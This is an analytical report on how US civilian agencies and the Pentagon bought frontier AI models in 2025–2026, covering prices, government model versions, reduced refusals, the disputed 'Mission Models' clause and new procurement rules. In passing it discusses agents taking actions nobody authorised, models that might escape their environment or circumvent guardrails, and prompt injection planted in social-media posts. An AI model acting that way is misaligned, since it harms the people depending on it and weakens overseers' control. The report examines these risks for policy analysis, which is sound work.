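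Khlaaf argued that commercial models are a much bigger security risk than models built for the military from the start, an alternative CDAO could have pursued. CDAO seems to have passed over purpose-built models, since it had adopted what it called a "commercial-first approach". That doesn't mean it rejected a conservative tier, because a purpose-built model might be just as agentic as a commercial one, or much less capable for reasons unrelated to caution.

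### A dollar per agency

Civilian agencies could buy frontier models even more cheaply. Through its OneGov programme, GSA bargains on behalf of the whole federal government. On 6 August 2025, GSA (2025) announced that any federal agency could license ChatGPT Enterprise, OpenAI's product for large organisations, for all its staff at a total of $1 a year. GSA then added Claude on 12 August (GSA, 2025), Google's Gemini on 21 August (GSA, 2025) and xAI's Grok on 25 September (GSA, 2025). The Claude offer also covered Congress and the courts.

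| Company | Product | Price per agency | Original term |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | ChatGPT Enterprise | $1.00 | One year |
| Anthropic | Claude for Enterprise and Claude for Government | $1.00 | Up to one year |
| Google | Gemini for Government | $0.47 | Through 2026 |
| xAI | Grok models | $0.42 | 18 months |

The civilian licences covered the companies' main products. OpenAI's *Providing ChatGPT to the entire U.S. federal workforce* (2025) promised agencies "our leading frontier models", and OpenAI released GPT-5 the next day. Anthropic's licence came with "continuous updates" as the company released new models. Google's included ready-made agents, such as one for long research tasks, and a tool for staff to build their own. An agency that wanted only a chat window could leave the agents unused, but Google's price was 47 cents either way.

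The prices were far below what the products had cost before. A GSA spokesperson told the Washington Examiner (*GSA partners with OpenAI to give federal agencies access to ChatGPT*) that the same version of ChatGPT had been on the government's price list at $191 per user per year. Under the new deal, an agency with 1,000 users paid $1 instead of $191,000.

An agency's decision to sign up shows only that it expected the product to be worth more than a dollar plus the effort of setting it up. The agency might value ChatGPT at $191,000, at ten times that, or at barely enough to justify the setup. The purchase also doesn't show which product the agency liked best, because it could take all four for $2.89.

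GSA estimates that OneGov's AI agreements have saved about $1.4 billion and widened access for roughly 3.5 million federal employees, which is about $400 each. This estimate has the same problem, because the agencies saved that much only if they would otherwise have bought licences for all those employees at the old prices, and most agencies probably would not have.

Near-zero prices could have made it easier to test whether civil servants prefer capability or caution, because price cannot explain which product people use when all of them cost about the same. It would have been a decent test if GSA had also listed a conservative, less agentic model for a dollar and published how much each agency used each model. The list had no such model. According to Fortune (2025), GSA also announced that it would work with Meta to get free access to the Llama models, but Meta had not designed these to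 be less agentic either.

The companies also had reason to sell at such a loss because staff who spend a year with a product learn how it works and build their work around it, and their agency may then pay to keep it. Fortune reported that GSA kept the deals short so that no single model would dominate.

### When the introductory prices ran out

In September 2026 GSA announced a second agreement with OpenAI, which would replace the flat fee with usage-based charges from 1 October. For 27 months, agencies get half off OpenAI's normal price per token (a short piece of text, often part of a word), with no minimum commitment. The head of GSA's purchasing arm said the first deals had existed because agencies wanted to try the technology "before committing to a lengthy acquisition". The change came just as the Anthropic and Google offers were due to expire (Robles, 2026, *GSA unveils new, token-based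 OneGov discount with OpenAI*).

Anthropic also moved away from near-free pricing a little later. Will (2026), in *Anthropic extends its GSA OneGov deal for Claude by one month*, reported that the $1 offer would run until 31 October. Agencies would then get 40% off the price per token, according to Wilkinson (2026) in *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts*. Will (2026), in *USAi is no longer free for federal agencies, website update says*, reported that GSA had begun charging agencies for USAi, its own previously free platform.

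Charging by the token changes what can be learned from an agency's bill, because agents use far more text than chat models. Suppose a clerk's question about a benefits claim takes 2,000 tokens in total, including the answer. An agent that handles the whole claim might use 400,000 tokens over 100 steps as it opens files, checks rules and corrects its own mistakes. The clerk's office paid nothing extra for either under the flat fee. At the same price per token, the agent now costs 200 times as much as the answer, and the office will use it only if a finished claim is worth that much.

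From October 2026, spending by civilian agencies could start to show how much they value agents over plain answers, if GSA publishes it in enough detail. The comparison would still be between two ways of using the same RL-trained models. Google has delayed this comparison for Gemini by again extending its 47-cent deal, which ran out on 15 November. Will (2026) reported the extension three days later in *Google again extends GSA OneGov deal for Gemini*.

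## Models built for government users

Developers also sell government versions of their models. If a developer had agreed to an agency's request for a less agentic model, that model would probably be among these. But the government versions differ from the commercial ones mainly in where they run and who can see the data. Only Anthropic has described in any detail how its government model behaves differently, and one difference is that it refuses fewer requests. According to a disputed contract document, the Pentagon wanted fewer refusals from OpenAI's models too.

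### What the developers changed

Among these products, ChatGPT Gov differed least from the commercial version. It offered agencies GPT-4o, then OpenAI's flagship model, with many of the features of the company's product for large organisations (OpenAI, *Introducing ChatGPT Gov*, 2025). Unlike that product, it could run in an agency's own part of Microsoft's cloud, which made it easier to meet security rules such as IL5. OpenAI's ordinary usage policies still applied.

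ChatGPT Mil, which OpenAI made for the Pentagon, reached the GenAI.mil portal in August 2026. A defence official said in Nextgov/FCW's *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (2026) that sensitive unclassified information "cannot be on a commercial model", so ChatGPT Mil had to run in a separate environment. OpenAI had promised in *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* (2026) that the Pentagon's data would stay there and would not be used to train the company's public or commercial models.

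In the same Nextgov/FCW article, a former defence official says that DISA builds the environment and the National Security Agency looks for ways that attackers might get in or the model might get out. So the government does consider that a model might do something nobody authorised, and it responds by testing the environment around the model. CDAO took a similar approach in 2025, when its call for proposals sought filters and monitoring around a finished model.

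Google Cloud promises government agencies "the same powerful technology used by our commercial enterprise customers", including its newest models. It also pledges not to train its foundation models on customers' data. Administrators get a register of active agents and a filter called Model Armor, which Google Cloud says protects against leaks, harmful content and prompt injection (instructions hidden in text the model will read). Constellation Research's *Google Public Sector lands new clearances for Gemini, authorizations for Air Force* reports that Gemini is also cleared for secret and top-secret work on a separately hosted version of Google's cloud, where agencies can use it to build agents.

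Grok for Government began as a bundle of xAI's commercial products, including the Grok 4 model and its search and tool-use features. xAI (2025) also promised engineers with security clearances and custom models for national security. Five months later, xAI's *Supporting the DOW's mission with AI* (2025) announced "government-optimized foundation models" for classified work, but did not explain what xAI would optimise them for. It also offered Pentagon users live information from the social network X. Live posts could help an analyst, but anyone can post on X, including someone trying to plant instructions for an agent to read.

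Anthropic changed the model itself for government customers, and says it based the changes on their feedback. According to its *Claude Gov models for U.S. national security customers* (2025), the models refuse less when handling classified information, understand intelligence and defence documents better, are more proficient in languages and dialects that matter to national security, and interpret complex cybersecurity data better. Only people who work in classified environments can use them, and a source told Nextgov/FCW that these include top-secret environments (*Anthropic introduces new Claude Gov models with national security focus*).

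Anthropic probably trained these models further, because instructions alone are very unlikely to teach a model a dialect. The company has not said whether the training material was classified. The models' improvement doesn't show that it was, because a model could learn a lot about intelligence reports from declassified ones.

| Product | Hosting and data | Announced changes to the model | Kept from the commercial product |
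|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Gov | Classified networks, up to top secret | Fewer refusals on classified material; better with intelligence documents, languages and cybersecurity data | The same safety testing |
| ChatGPT Gov | The agency's own Microsoft cloud | None | GPT-4o, many business features, usage policies |
| ChatGPT Mil | Separate government cloud at IL5; no training of public or commercial models on Pentagon data | "Custom version", no details | Chat, files, projects and custom GPTs |
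| Gemini for Government | Google's cloud, up to IL5, and separate hosting for classified work; no training of foundation models on customer data | None | Gemini models, ready-made agents and tools for building agents |
| Grok for Government | IL5 | Custom models promised, no details | Grok models, search and tool use |

### Whether any version is less agentic

None of the four developers has publicly described its government version as less capable, less agentic or trained with less reinforcement learning. Anthropic instead promised "enhanced performance" on government tasks, and xAI advertised "agentic tools". The Pentagon, under its newer name, the Department of War, said in *The War Department Unleashes AI on New GenAI.mil Platform* (2025) that Gemini for Government "empowers intelligent agentic workflows".

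ChatGPT Mil comes closest to an exception. The Department of War announced that it would start with chat, files, projects and custom GPTs, which are copies of ChatGPT that a user sets up for a particular job. Commercial ChatGPT also includes agents that carry out long tasks, so the military seems to have received a more limited product at launch. But the department said more features would follow and did not mention risk as a reason for the delay. Staff who wanted agents could use Gemini on the same portal. ChatGPT Mil is therefore a restricted, probably temporary interface rather than a conservative tier.

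Grok for Government lets users choose how it reasons. The Department of War lists three modes, called Auto, Fast and Expert. Fast presumably answers after less reasoning. The department presents the modes as a convenience and doesn't suggest that any of them is safer.

Officials at OpenAI and the Pentagon told Nextgov/FCW that they did not want to use the models on GenAI.mil for combat. OpenAI's stated reason was that ChatGPT is a poor fit for combat because it needs a connection and a lot of computing power. The Pentagon was testing other tools for combat.

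The developers have not mentioned a less agentic version, but this is only moderate evidence that none exists. A company may have changed its training without announcing it, and few companies advertise that a product does less. However, if government buyers had been asking for less agency, a developer that supplied it would have had a strong reason to say so.

Claude Gov is better evidence of what government customers want, because Anthropic built it in response to their requests. Every change Anthropic announced makes the model more useful or more willing to help. Agencies with top-secret work could therefore ask for a different model, and nothing in the public record indicates that they asked for a less agentic one.

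They may also have known that Anthropic would say no to making a model with less outcome-based RL. A developer would probably have to go back to a copy saved earlier in training, then redo the later stages and the safety tests. Anthropic might not do that for a few agencies, but it might reduce refusals for them, which takes a fairly modest amount of extra training on a finished model.

### How a model comes to refuse less

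Developers train models to refuse some requests, and the share of requests that a model declines is its refusal rate. OpenAI (2026) said that it shapes its commercial models' behaviour according to its Model Spec, a published set of principles, so that they do not help with violence, terrorism, persecution or mass domestic surveillance. But a model cannot check who is asking, so a commercial model may treat a page marked "top secret" as a leak and decline to summarise it for an analyst whose job is to read it.

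Further training is one way to fix needless refusals. The developer collects requests that the customer considers legitimate, writes good answers to them, and trains the model to imitate those answers. Alternatively, it can use reinforcement learning and give needless refusals a low reward. Either method changes the model's weights, so the new behaviour persists whatever instructions the model later receives. The training may also have a wider effect than intended, so that a model trained to discuss secret cables becomes more likely to help with other things it used to refuse.

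A developer or agency can also change the system instructions, the text that the model receives before each conversation. For example, the instructions might say that everyone on the network holds a clearance and may discuss classified documents. Changing them takes minutes and is easy to undo, but it has less effect than changing the model's weights. A well-trained model should still refuse to help make a nerve agent, even if instructed to be helpful. An agency that controls the system instructions can lower the refusal rate somewhat without asking the developer.

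Many systems also have classifiers, separate models that check requests and answers and block some of them. An agency whose model almost never refuses could therefore still have many of its requests blocked, which looks much like a refusal to the user.

A model's refusal rate alone does not show which refusals the developer has removed. Suppose an office sends a model 1,000 requests a month and the model refuses 60 of them (6%), 50 because of classification markings and 10 because they ask for something illegal, such as tracking an American journalist. If the developer fixes only the problem with the markings, the rate falls to 1%. The rate reaches zero only if the model also stops refusing the illegal requests, so a buyer who asks only for the lowest possible rate is asking the developer to remove that safeguard.

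The greater willingness that Anthropic claims for Claude Gov is limited to handling classified information. Anthropic also says that the models "underwent the same rigorous safety testing" as its others. Both can be true, because a model can be more willing to read secret documents and still refuse to help build a biological weapon. But undergoing tests does not mean passing them, and the announcement included no scores. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether Claude Gov did as well on the tests as the commercial Claude, or whether its extra willingness extends beyond classified material.

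In *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), OpenAI, a competitor of Anthropic, wrote that other labs had "reduced or removed their safety guardrails" in national-security work and relied mainly on usage policies. It didn't name the labs in that sentence, but it had just claimed that its agreement had more guardrails than any earlier one, "including Anthropic's". OpenAI offered no evidence and was defending a deal that Anthropic had refused, so its claim is weak support for the idea that Claude Gov is less safe.

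### Fewer refusals and more agency

Which tasks a model refuses is separate from its agency, meaning how much it does on its own once it has started a task. A chat model that answers every question about an intercepted message, then waits for the next one, refuses nothing but has very little agency. A programming agent may refuse all weapons-related tasks and still take 300 steps without approval on the tasks it accepts.

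Refusing a user's request is a different problem from taking an unauthorised action, which means doing something nobody asked for. Training that reduces refusals does not necessarily affect unauthorised actions.

Refusals add up over a long job just as errors do. An agent with a 1% chance of refusing at each of 50 steps will get through only about 60% of its jobs without refusing. An office that buys agents therefore has more reason to want few refusals than one that buys a chatbot. It also takes a greater risk by reducing them, because a refusal partway through a harmful job may be the last thing that stops it.

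A government that wants fewer refusals could still accept a conservative tier of models. A developer could train a model in that tier to discuss targets, secret sources or nuclear weapons freely with cleared staff but leave every action to them. That might appeal to an intelligence analyst who mainly wants frank advice.

### The dispute over "Mission Models"

In September 2026, The Intercept reported that the Pentagon had asked OpenAI for models that would rarely refuse its requests. The report cited a document from The Intercept's lawsuit, labelled P00003, which updated OpenAI's 2025 prototype agreement. Under the update, OpenAI was to test, evaluate and refine "OpenAI Mission Models" on "national security problem sets", among other deliverables. The document defined Mission Models as models that "are designed for national security use cases and have minimal refusal rates".

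The released pages do not explain what the problem sets were or which requests the models should stop refusing. Khlaaf, the former OpenAI safety engineer, told The Intercept that the phrase probably meant "little or no safeguards on the model being used". It could also mean something closer to Claude Gov, which no longer refuses to work with classified documents, but the definition is not limited to that. When The Intercept asked the consumer version of ChatGPT to help rank targets for drone strikes, it refused. A military planner who does this work legally would need a model that does not refuse, which is a much bigger change than letting a model handle classified documents.

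The Intercept had two other reasons, besides the missing draft label, to think the clause was final. A separate document signed by both sides on 6 February 2026 indicated that OpenAI had agreed that day to an expanded P00003. And when The Intercept asked whether the document with the clause was final, a Justice Department lawyer representing the Pentagon said it was the signed and executed version.

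The newspaper also contacted OpenAI. Hours after confirming the document, the government's lawyer said to disregard the confirmation because the Pentagon needed more time to investigate. Trevor Tiedeman, an assistant to the Pentagon's research chief, then told The Intercept that there might be "some stray voltage or wires crossing". He thought the document might be a draft but was not sure. He promised a full explanation and said he would look into sharing the correct version, then stopped answering. Days later the lawyer said the document was not the final version and the correct one would follow, but gave no definite date.

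In a firmer denial, OpenAI spokesperson Nate Evans said the company had never agreed to language requiring minimal refusal rates. He said the Pentagon proposed the clause, OpenAI rejected it, and the Pentagon removed it before the two sides signed. Pentagon spokesperson Jacob Bliss said only that the phrase "does not appear in any active Department of War contract with OpenAI". That would be true even if the phrase had appeared in an earlier contract that has since been replaced.

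OpenAI signed the next version, an update for classified networks, on 27 February. It has the same heading about testing and refining Mission Models, but officials blacked out all the text below it. They also blacked out a section called "System Oversight", which according to The Intercept has no counterpart in the documents released for Google and xAI. The Mission Models heading suggests that OpenAI still had special national-security models to deliver, whatever the new definition was.

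A day after signing, OpenAI wrote that it was not giving the Pentagon "guardrails off" or "non-safety trained models". It said it kept full control of its safety systems, including classifiers, and was unwilling to remove important safeguards to improve performance on national-security work. This fits its later account that it had rejected the clause. These statements do not fully rule out a model that rarely refuses, because the classifiers could still block some requests that the model would not refuse.

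It is plausible that the released document was a draft. Contracts go through several versions, the 6 February signature may belong to a version of P00003 without the clause, and government offices do sometimes release the wrong papers. The signed text could support this explanation, but neither OpenAI nor the Pentagon gave it to the newspaper.

Who proposed the clause is better evidence of what the buyer wanted than whether the final contract included it. OpenAI says the Pentagon proposed it, so at least some officials there wanted a model that would rarely refuse. If OpenAI's account is right, the Pentagon also signed without the clause, which means it preferred OpenAI's models with the company's safeguards to no OpenAI models. The clause, as released, did not specify whether the model should be more or less agentic.

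The signed version could show whether OpenAI agreed to a narrower form of the request, such as fewer refusals only when working with classified documents. The Pentagon does not appear to have released it by early December 2026.

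## The 2026 rules that made the newest model a buying criterion

Until 2026, outsiders had to use contract notices and press releases to infer what kind of AI the Pentagon wanted. On 9 January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth stated in writing that the department should be able to deploy each new model within 30 days of its public release. In June, President Trump told all the national-security agencies to get the most advanced models "without delay", but he also required their AI to be steerable, controllable and tested. Neither man ruled out a conservative tier, but Hegseth's rules would make one hard to sell and Trump's leave little room for one.

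### Hegseth's memorandum

In the memorandum to senior leaders (Department of War, 2026), Hegseth described military AI as a race and complained about working with models that are "months or years old". He told CDAO to arrange with vendors for the latest models to be deployable within 30 days, and made this "a primary procurement criterion". The target was ambitious but not absurd, given that GPT-5.2 reached the top-secret cloud in five weeks, a few days after Hegseth signed, while GPT-4 had taken more than a year. Most staff would get the models through the GenAI.mil portal, and it was not yet clear whether the Pentagon could keep up that pace there.

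Hegseth made "model objectivity" a primary criterion alongside speed. He told CDAO to write benchmarks for it within 90 days, because he wanted to exclude models whose ideological "tuning" gets in the way of truthful answers. An honest predictor of the kind Bengio and colleagues propose might do well on a fair test of objectivity. But being less likely to act on its own would not raise its score, and Hegseth did not make a low rate of unauthorised actions a criterion.

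He also told CDAO to measure how much people use each AI system and how much it helps their missions. Future funding would depend mainly on those figures. This funding rule could hurt a conservative tier more than the 30-day rule does because, as with the 2025 prototypes, finished work is much easier to notice than a rare unauthorised action.

Two of Hegseth's seven pace-setting projects are explicitly about agents. Enterprise Agents covers office work, and Agent Network covers "battle management and decision support, from campaign planning to kill chain execution". A kill chain is the series of steps from finding a target to striking it, so an unauthorised action in one could kill someone, whereas the uses OpenAI proposed in 2025 were mostly administrative. "Decision support" suggests that people would still decide, and Hegseth ordered development and experiments, not immediate use in combat.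 Still, this is the clearest evidence so far that a high-stakes buyer wants agents for some of its most dangerous work.

Hegseth also wrote that the Pentagon had to accept "imperfect alignment" because moving too slowly was the greater risk. AI researchers use "alignment" to mean that a model's behaviour matches what people intend. If Hegseth meant that, he knowingly accepted the danger that a conservative tier is supposed to reduce.

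He may have meant agreement between offices on a plan, which officials also call alignment. According to NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), he used almost the same words in a January speech, just after complaining about "staffing and committee cycles measured in months and years". The memorandum does not define the term. The sentence is therefore strong evidence that he did not want to wait, but weaker evidence that he had considered the risk of misaligned AI and accepted it.

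Impatience alone could still weaken the case for a conservative tier. Hegseth wanted officials to remove obstacles in areas including security authorisation, testing and certification, and he set up a monthly "Barrier Removal Board" that can waive any requirement not set by statute. The board might only abolish duplicate paperwork, but it might also waive the tests that would show a buyer how often each model does something unauthorised. Without those figures, a buyer has little reason to pay for a safer model.

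The memorandum also introduced the "any lawful use" requirement, and within weeks the Pentagon and Anthropic were in dispute over it. Hegseth wanted models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". He gave the Pentagon's acquisition chief 180 days to add standard language requiring this to every contract for AI services.

The requirement restricts a developer's policies but not its training methods, so a model that is bad at working alone would comply. A developer probably could not sell a model on the condition that the Pentagon use it only for advice. The Pentagon could give the model tools and let it work on its own, much as Palantir's insurance customer did with earlier versions of Claude. A developer that wanted the model to be cautious would have to train it to be, because it could not require caution in the contract.

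### What 30 days does to a slower supplier

The 30 days start when a model becomes public, so a conservative tier could technically comply with the rule. Suppose a developer releases a new flagship model every 90 days and needs 120 days after each release to build and test a conservative version from the same pretrained model. If it releases that version on day 120 and the Pentagon deploys it on day 150, the deployment meets the deadline.

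But the developer released its next flagship on day 90, and the Pentagon deployed that one on day 120. Anyone using the conservative version is therefore a generation behind from the start. When that version is replaced, the flagship it corresponds to will be 240 days old. Finishing the paperwork in only 30 days will not satisfy an official who shares Hegseth's dislike of models that are months old.

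The developer could close the gap by testing less, which would defeat the purpose. It could build both versions at once, but it would need more staff and chips for a product with an uncertain market. If it held back the flagship until both were ready, it would lose commercial sales.

The deadline also limits how much testing the Pentagon can do itself. Suppose it wants to confirm that a model does something unauthorised in fewer than one job in 1,000. A model with a rate of exactly one in 1,000 would complete 3,000 trial jobs without an incident only about 5% of the time, since 0.999^3,000 is about 0.05. So 3,000 incident-free jobs would be fairly strong evidence that the rate is lower, and the Pentagon could run them in 30 days at 100 a day. Confirming a rate below one in 10,000 would take about 30,000 incident-free jobs, or 1,000 a day. That may be feasible for short jobs that software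 can check, but not if an expert has to read the record of each one.

A safer model therefore needs more testing to prove its advantage, so a short deadline hurts a supplier whose main selling point is safety. The supplier could do the testing before release, when the deadline period has not yet started, but the Pentagon would then have to rely on the supplier's figures or get early access to the model.

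Updating quickly can also be safer, because newer models are often more reliable and an agency that takes a year to update will keep using a model whose flaws the developer has already fixed. Hegseth wrote that frontier models were becoming "smarter and more robust every day". This is a good reason to replace an old agent with a better one, but it does not help much in choosing between a new agent and an equally new conservative model.

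### What NSM-25 had required

Trump's June memorandum, NSPM-11, replaced National Security Memorandum 25 (NSM-25), which President Biden had issued in October 2024. Biden also wanted agencies to adopt AI and buy it faster, but a framework issued alongside NSM-25 set limits that depended on how agencies used AI.

The framework banned some uses of AI, such as removing human control over actions critical to a president's decision to start or stop using nuclear weapons. For uses it classed as high-impact, agencies had to weigh the expected benefits against the risks, test the system under realistic conditions, train its operators, monitor it and keep people responsible for overseeing it. Their chief AI officers could waive these requirements. NSM-25 also directed the AI Safety Institute, a government testing body, to seek voluntary tests of at least two frontier models before their release. The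 tests were to assess, among other things, whether a model could carry out malicious acts autonomously.

These rules did not direct agencies to buy less agentic models, but they would have helped someone who wanted to. An office that must document the risks of a high-impact use can record in that document that one model exceeds its instructions less often than another.

In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), Trump rescinded NSM-25 "and associated guidance", which presumably includes the framework. He gave officials 90 days to write a new policy on governing AI in national-security systems, and asked them to keep it close to the rules for civilian agencies where appropriate. The civilian rules also require tests, impact assessments and human oversight for high-impact uses, so the new policy could restore much of what Biden required.

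### The room that NSPM-11 leaves

Trump grouped his policy under four headings: adoption, adaptation, assurance and accountability. The instructions on adoption are close to Hegseth's. The defence and intelligence agencies had 120 days to revise their purchasing so that they could quickly bring in "the most advanced AI models from multiple vendors". The aim was to close the capability gap between the models available to the public and those available to national-security staff. A conservative tier would deliberately keep a small gap.

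The instructions on adaptation leave more room for less agentic models. Agencies must choose technology that is "optimized for their intended use", and may customise a model or build their own when security or the mission makes a commercial product unsuitable. An analyst who wants a second opinion on a report does not need a model trained to take 300 steps at a command line. An official could reasonably cite these instructions to buy the analyst a less agentic model, but they do not require the official to consider one.

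For assurance, Trump required all AI that these agencies adopt to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. How much this would help a conservative tier depends on how those terms are defined.

| Requirement | What it means in NSPM-11 | Likely effect on a conservative tier |
|---|---|---|
| Reliable | Performs as required without failing, under given conditions | Helps if an unauthorised action counts as a failure; hurts if only unfinished tasks do |
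| Robust | Keeps up its performance in varied and unplanned conditions | Unclear, because RL can teach a model to recover from errors but also to pursue the wrong goal |
| Steerable | People can shape its internal behaviour towards chosen objectives | Probably no advantage |
| Controllable | People can monitor what it does and correct it | Some advantage, because there are fewer unapproved steps to monitor |

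An ordinary RL-trained agent could plausibly pass on all four counts if it came with good logs and a way to stop it. Steerability is defined for a system that pursues objectives, so it fits an agent better than a predictor that has none. NSPM-11 also defines "AI incident response" as dealing with problems such as degraded performance, lost data, malfunctions and attacks. This does not clearly cover an agent that finishes its job perfectly by doing something nobody authorised.

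The law firm Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026) predicts that agencies will turn the four headings into contract requirements. The details of those requirements could determine whether there is a market for a conservative tier. A limit of one unauthorised action per 10,000 jobs would give developers a reason to build a model that meets it, but they would sell their usual agent with a log added if contracts required only a record of everything the model did.

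Trump also used the assurance section to limit what vendors can do after a sale. Agencies must ensure that no company can disable or degrade a model that the forces depend on, or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval. Commanders have good reason to want this, but it also means that a developer that discovers dangerous behaviour in a model it has already delivered cannot simply withdraw it. A cautious buyer might therefore insist on more predictable models from the start. Trump instead called for testing and for more research on making AI reliable and controllable, which could in principle include work on less agentic models.

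### Whether the June directives were cautious

Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* (Arms Control Association), reads NSPM-11 and a 2 June executive order as a turn towards a "more cautious, custodial stance". He points to the demand for rigorous testing, the ban on unlawful surveillance and the power to end contracts with companies that repeatedly violate the policy. He thinks the administration changed its mind partly because of advanced models circumventing their guardrails and its dispute with Anthropic.

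Other readers saw the opposite. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes a move "from cautious governance first to speed of adoption first". *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), from the privacy group EPIC, dismisses the promises about civil liberties as "lip service".

These readings differ partly because they compare the new policies with different earlier ones. Klare compares the June directives with Trump's 2025 policies, which mostly removed rules, while Small Wars Journal compares NSPM-11 with Biden's NSM-25. Trump could be more cautious than he was in 2025 and still be less cautious than Biden.

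For purchases of AI, the reading that stresses speed fits the text better. Two of the restraints that Klare lists do not make the models any safer: the power to end contracts is a way to discipline vendors, and the restraint on unlawful surveillance covers only what was already illegal. The text does require testing, but Klare's shortened quotation overstates its prominence. He joins the words "To protect American warfighters" to the sentence about testing. In the original, those words introduce the rule that vendors must not be able to switch off a model, and testing follows as an addition.

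The executive order of 2 June is better evidence for Klare's view. By his account, the National Security Agency decides which systems are powerful enough to count as "covered frontier models", and developers can submit these for government review and fix any flaws before release. This could also ease the problem with the 30-day rule, since officials would see a model before the 30 days began. But the scheme is voluntary, and Fudan University's *From Industry Deregulation to Security Integration* (2026) describes it as a way to assess models' cyber capabilities, which is different from assessing what they might do unprompted. If Klare is right that misbehaving models worried the White House, it responded by asking for more inspection of the most capable models rather than asking for less agentic ones.

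### Which deadlines were met

Hegseth and Trump attached dates to most of their orders, but outsiders can check very few of them.

| Due in 2026 | Task | What is publicly known |
|---|---|---|
| 9 April | Benchmarks for model objectivity | Completion unclear |
| 8 July | "Any lawful use" terms in all contracts for AI services | The Pentagon was already insisting on the principle in February; full coverage unclear |
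| 9 July | First demonstrations by Hegseth's seven projects | GenAI.mil was already running; the others are unclear |
| 3 September | Revised Directive 3000.09 on autonomous weapons | No revision appears to be public |
| 3 September | New governance policy for national-security systems | Completion unclear |
| 3 September | Classified annex to NSPM-11 | Secret |
| 3 October | Faster purchasing, and standard methods for testing AI | Completion unclear; officials send the test methods to the White House before any publication |

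Directive 3000.09 is the most important of these documents for agents that might use force. The current version, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), sets guidelines meant to make failures of autonomous weapons less likely and less harmful. It requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year after that.

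A week later, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) objected in a letter to Hegseth, asking how the Pentagon would limit the risks if the new version sped up fielding, shortened testing or reduced human judgment. In NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, a Pentagon official said that a human is "always in the loop for critical operational decisions". That goes further than the directive, because "appropriate levels" of judgment need not mean that a person approves each strike.

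Michael Horowitz, who worked on the 2023 version as a Pentagon official, was less worried than Gallego. He told NOTUS that he trusts the military to put reliability first in the weapons it deploys. Soldiers do have a strong reason to avoid weapons that behave unpredictably, but a unit's experience with an agent may not protect it from rare failures.

It is also uncertain whether the directive would apply to the agents in Hegseth's Agent Network, which may choose targets without controlling a weapon. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the software that fuses sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike should itself count as a weapon system. If the Pentagon adopted that definition, some of these agents might have to pass the reviews required for autonomous weapons. That would give developers a reason to offer a version that only advises.

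Even those reviews may not be secure, because the directive is department policy, not law, and the Barrier Removal Board might in principle be able to waive parts of it. The Senate's draft of the annual defence bill would put some of the testing rules for fully autonomous weapons into law, where the board could not waive them, but NOTUS reported in June that the bill had not yet come to the floor.

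A GAO report of 14 October 2026 gives some idea of how well the Pentagon follows its existing rules. GAO surveyed officials from 10 of the department's more than 300 AI projects, including tools that identify targets and process surveillance. The sample is small, and some projects were at an early stage. According to NPR, six officials had identified risks in using their systems in operations, and four said their project's requirements did not match the Pentagon's 2021 principles for responsible AI. The office that helps teach those principles had filled three of its 10 posts by February. Three of the 10 officials surveyed did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their systems after deployment, although Trump's definition of a controllable system requires that people can monitor it.

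## GenAI.mil: what three million defence staff were given

Most Pentagon staff who use a frontier model reach it through GenAI.mil, so the portal is a good test of whether the department can deploy new models within Hegseth's 30 days. Deployment took about eight weeks for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and almost six months for OpenAI's GPT-5.4, the two cases that outsiders can measure. The Pentagon has let staff build their own agents on the portal since March 2026, so the delays probably come from securing sensitive data rather than from caution about capable AI.

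### From one supplier to three

GenAI.mil opened on 9 December 2025 with one product, Gemini for Government. About three million service members, civilian employees and contractors could use it for sensitive unclassified work (IL5). They could chat with the model, upload documents, and have it search the web or carry out longer research tasks. DefenseScoop's *The era of GenAI.mil is here* reported that a menu on the site suggested Grok, ChatGPT and Claude would follow.

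Google added Agent Designer on 10 March 2026. It lets staff build agents by describing them in ordinary language, without programming. The Department of War's *Launch of Agent Designer* promised that these agents could perform multi-step tasks and that staff could share them with their teams "for immediate deployment".

ChatGPT and Grok took much longer to reach GenAI.mil. The Pentagon agreed to add Grok in December 2025 and announced ChatGPT on 9 February 2026, but DefenseScoop's *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* reports that both were added on 31 August. Breaking Defense's *ChatGPT will be available to 3 million military users on GenAI.mil* (2026) reported that Grok was already on the site when ChatGPT was announced, which seems to be a mistake. Claude was never added because the Pentagon fell out with Anthropic first.

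### What the usage figures count

The portal passed one million users in its first two months, according to the Department of War's *GenAI.mil's Rapid Expansion Continues With OpenAI Partnership*. In late April, the Pentagon's chief data officer, Gavin Kliger, said it had more than 1.3 million active users, according to Nextgov's *Pentagon adds Google’s latest model to GenAI.mil as usage soars* (2026), which also reported that staff had built over 100,000 agents. By the time ChatGPT arrived on the portal, the Pentagon claimed 1.7 million users.

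The figures for September conflict. James Mazol, a senior Pentagon research official, told a conference on 22 September that 1.7 million people had used the portal and that about half a million used generative AI "pretty much every day" (Harper (2026), in *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million ‘power users’ as Pentagon pushes forward*). Two days later, Graham (2026), in *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*, reported more than 2 million users in a single week, which is higher than Mazol's total. Mazol's number may have been old, since Kelley (2026), in *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions*, had reported almost 1.7 million users in early July.

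Most of these totals include anyone who has used the portal even once. Prompt counts better show how heavily people used it. CDO Magazine (2026) reports that by late May, 1.3 million users had sent more than 57 million prompts, an average of about 44 each, or roughly two a week since the launch. Mazol's half a million heavy users probably sent most of them.

Staff had also run more than 870,000 agent sessions by then. Sessions aren't directly comparable to prompts, since one session may involve many steps, but chat was evidently still the usual way to use the portal. With at least 100,000 agents built, the average was fewer than nine sessions per agent, so people may have made many as experiments and then forgotten them.

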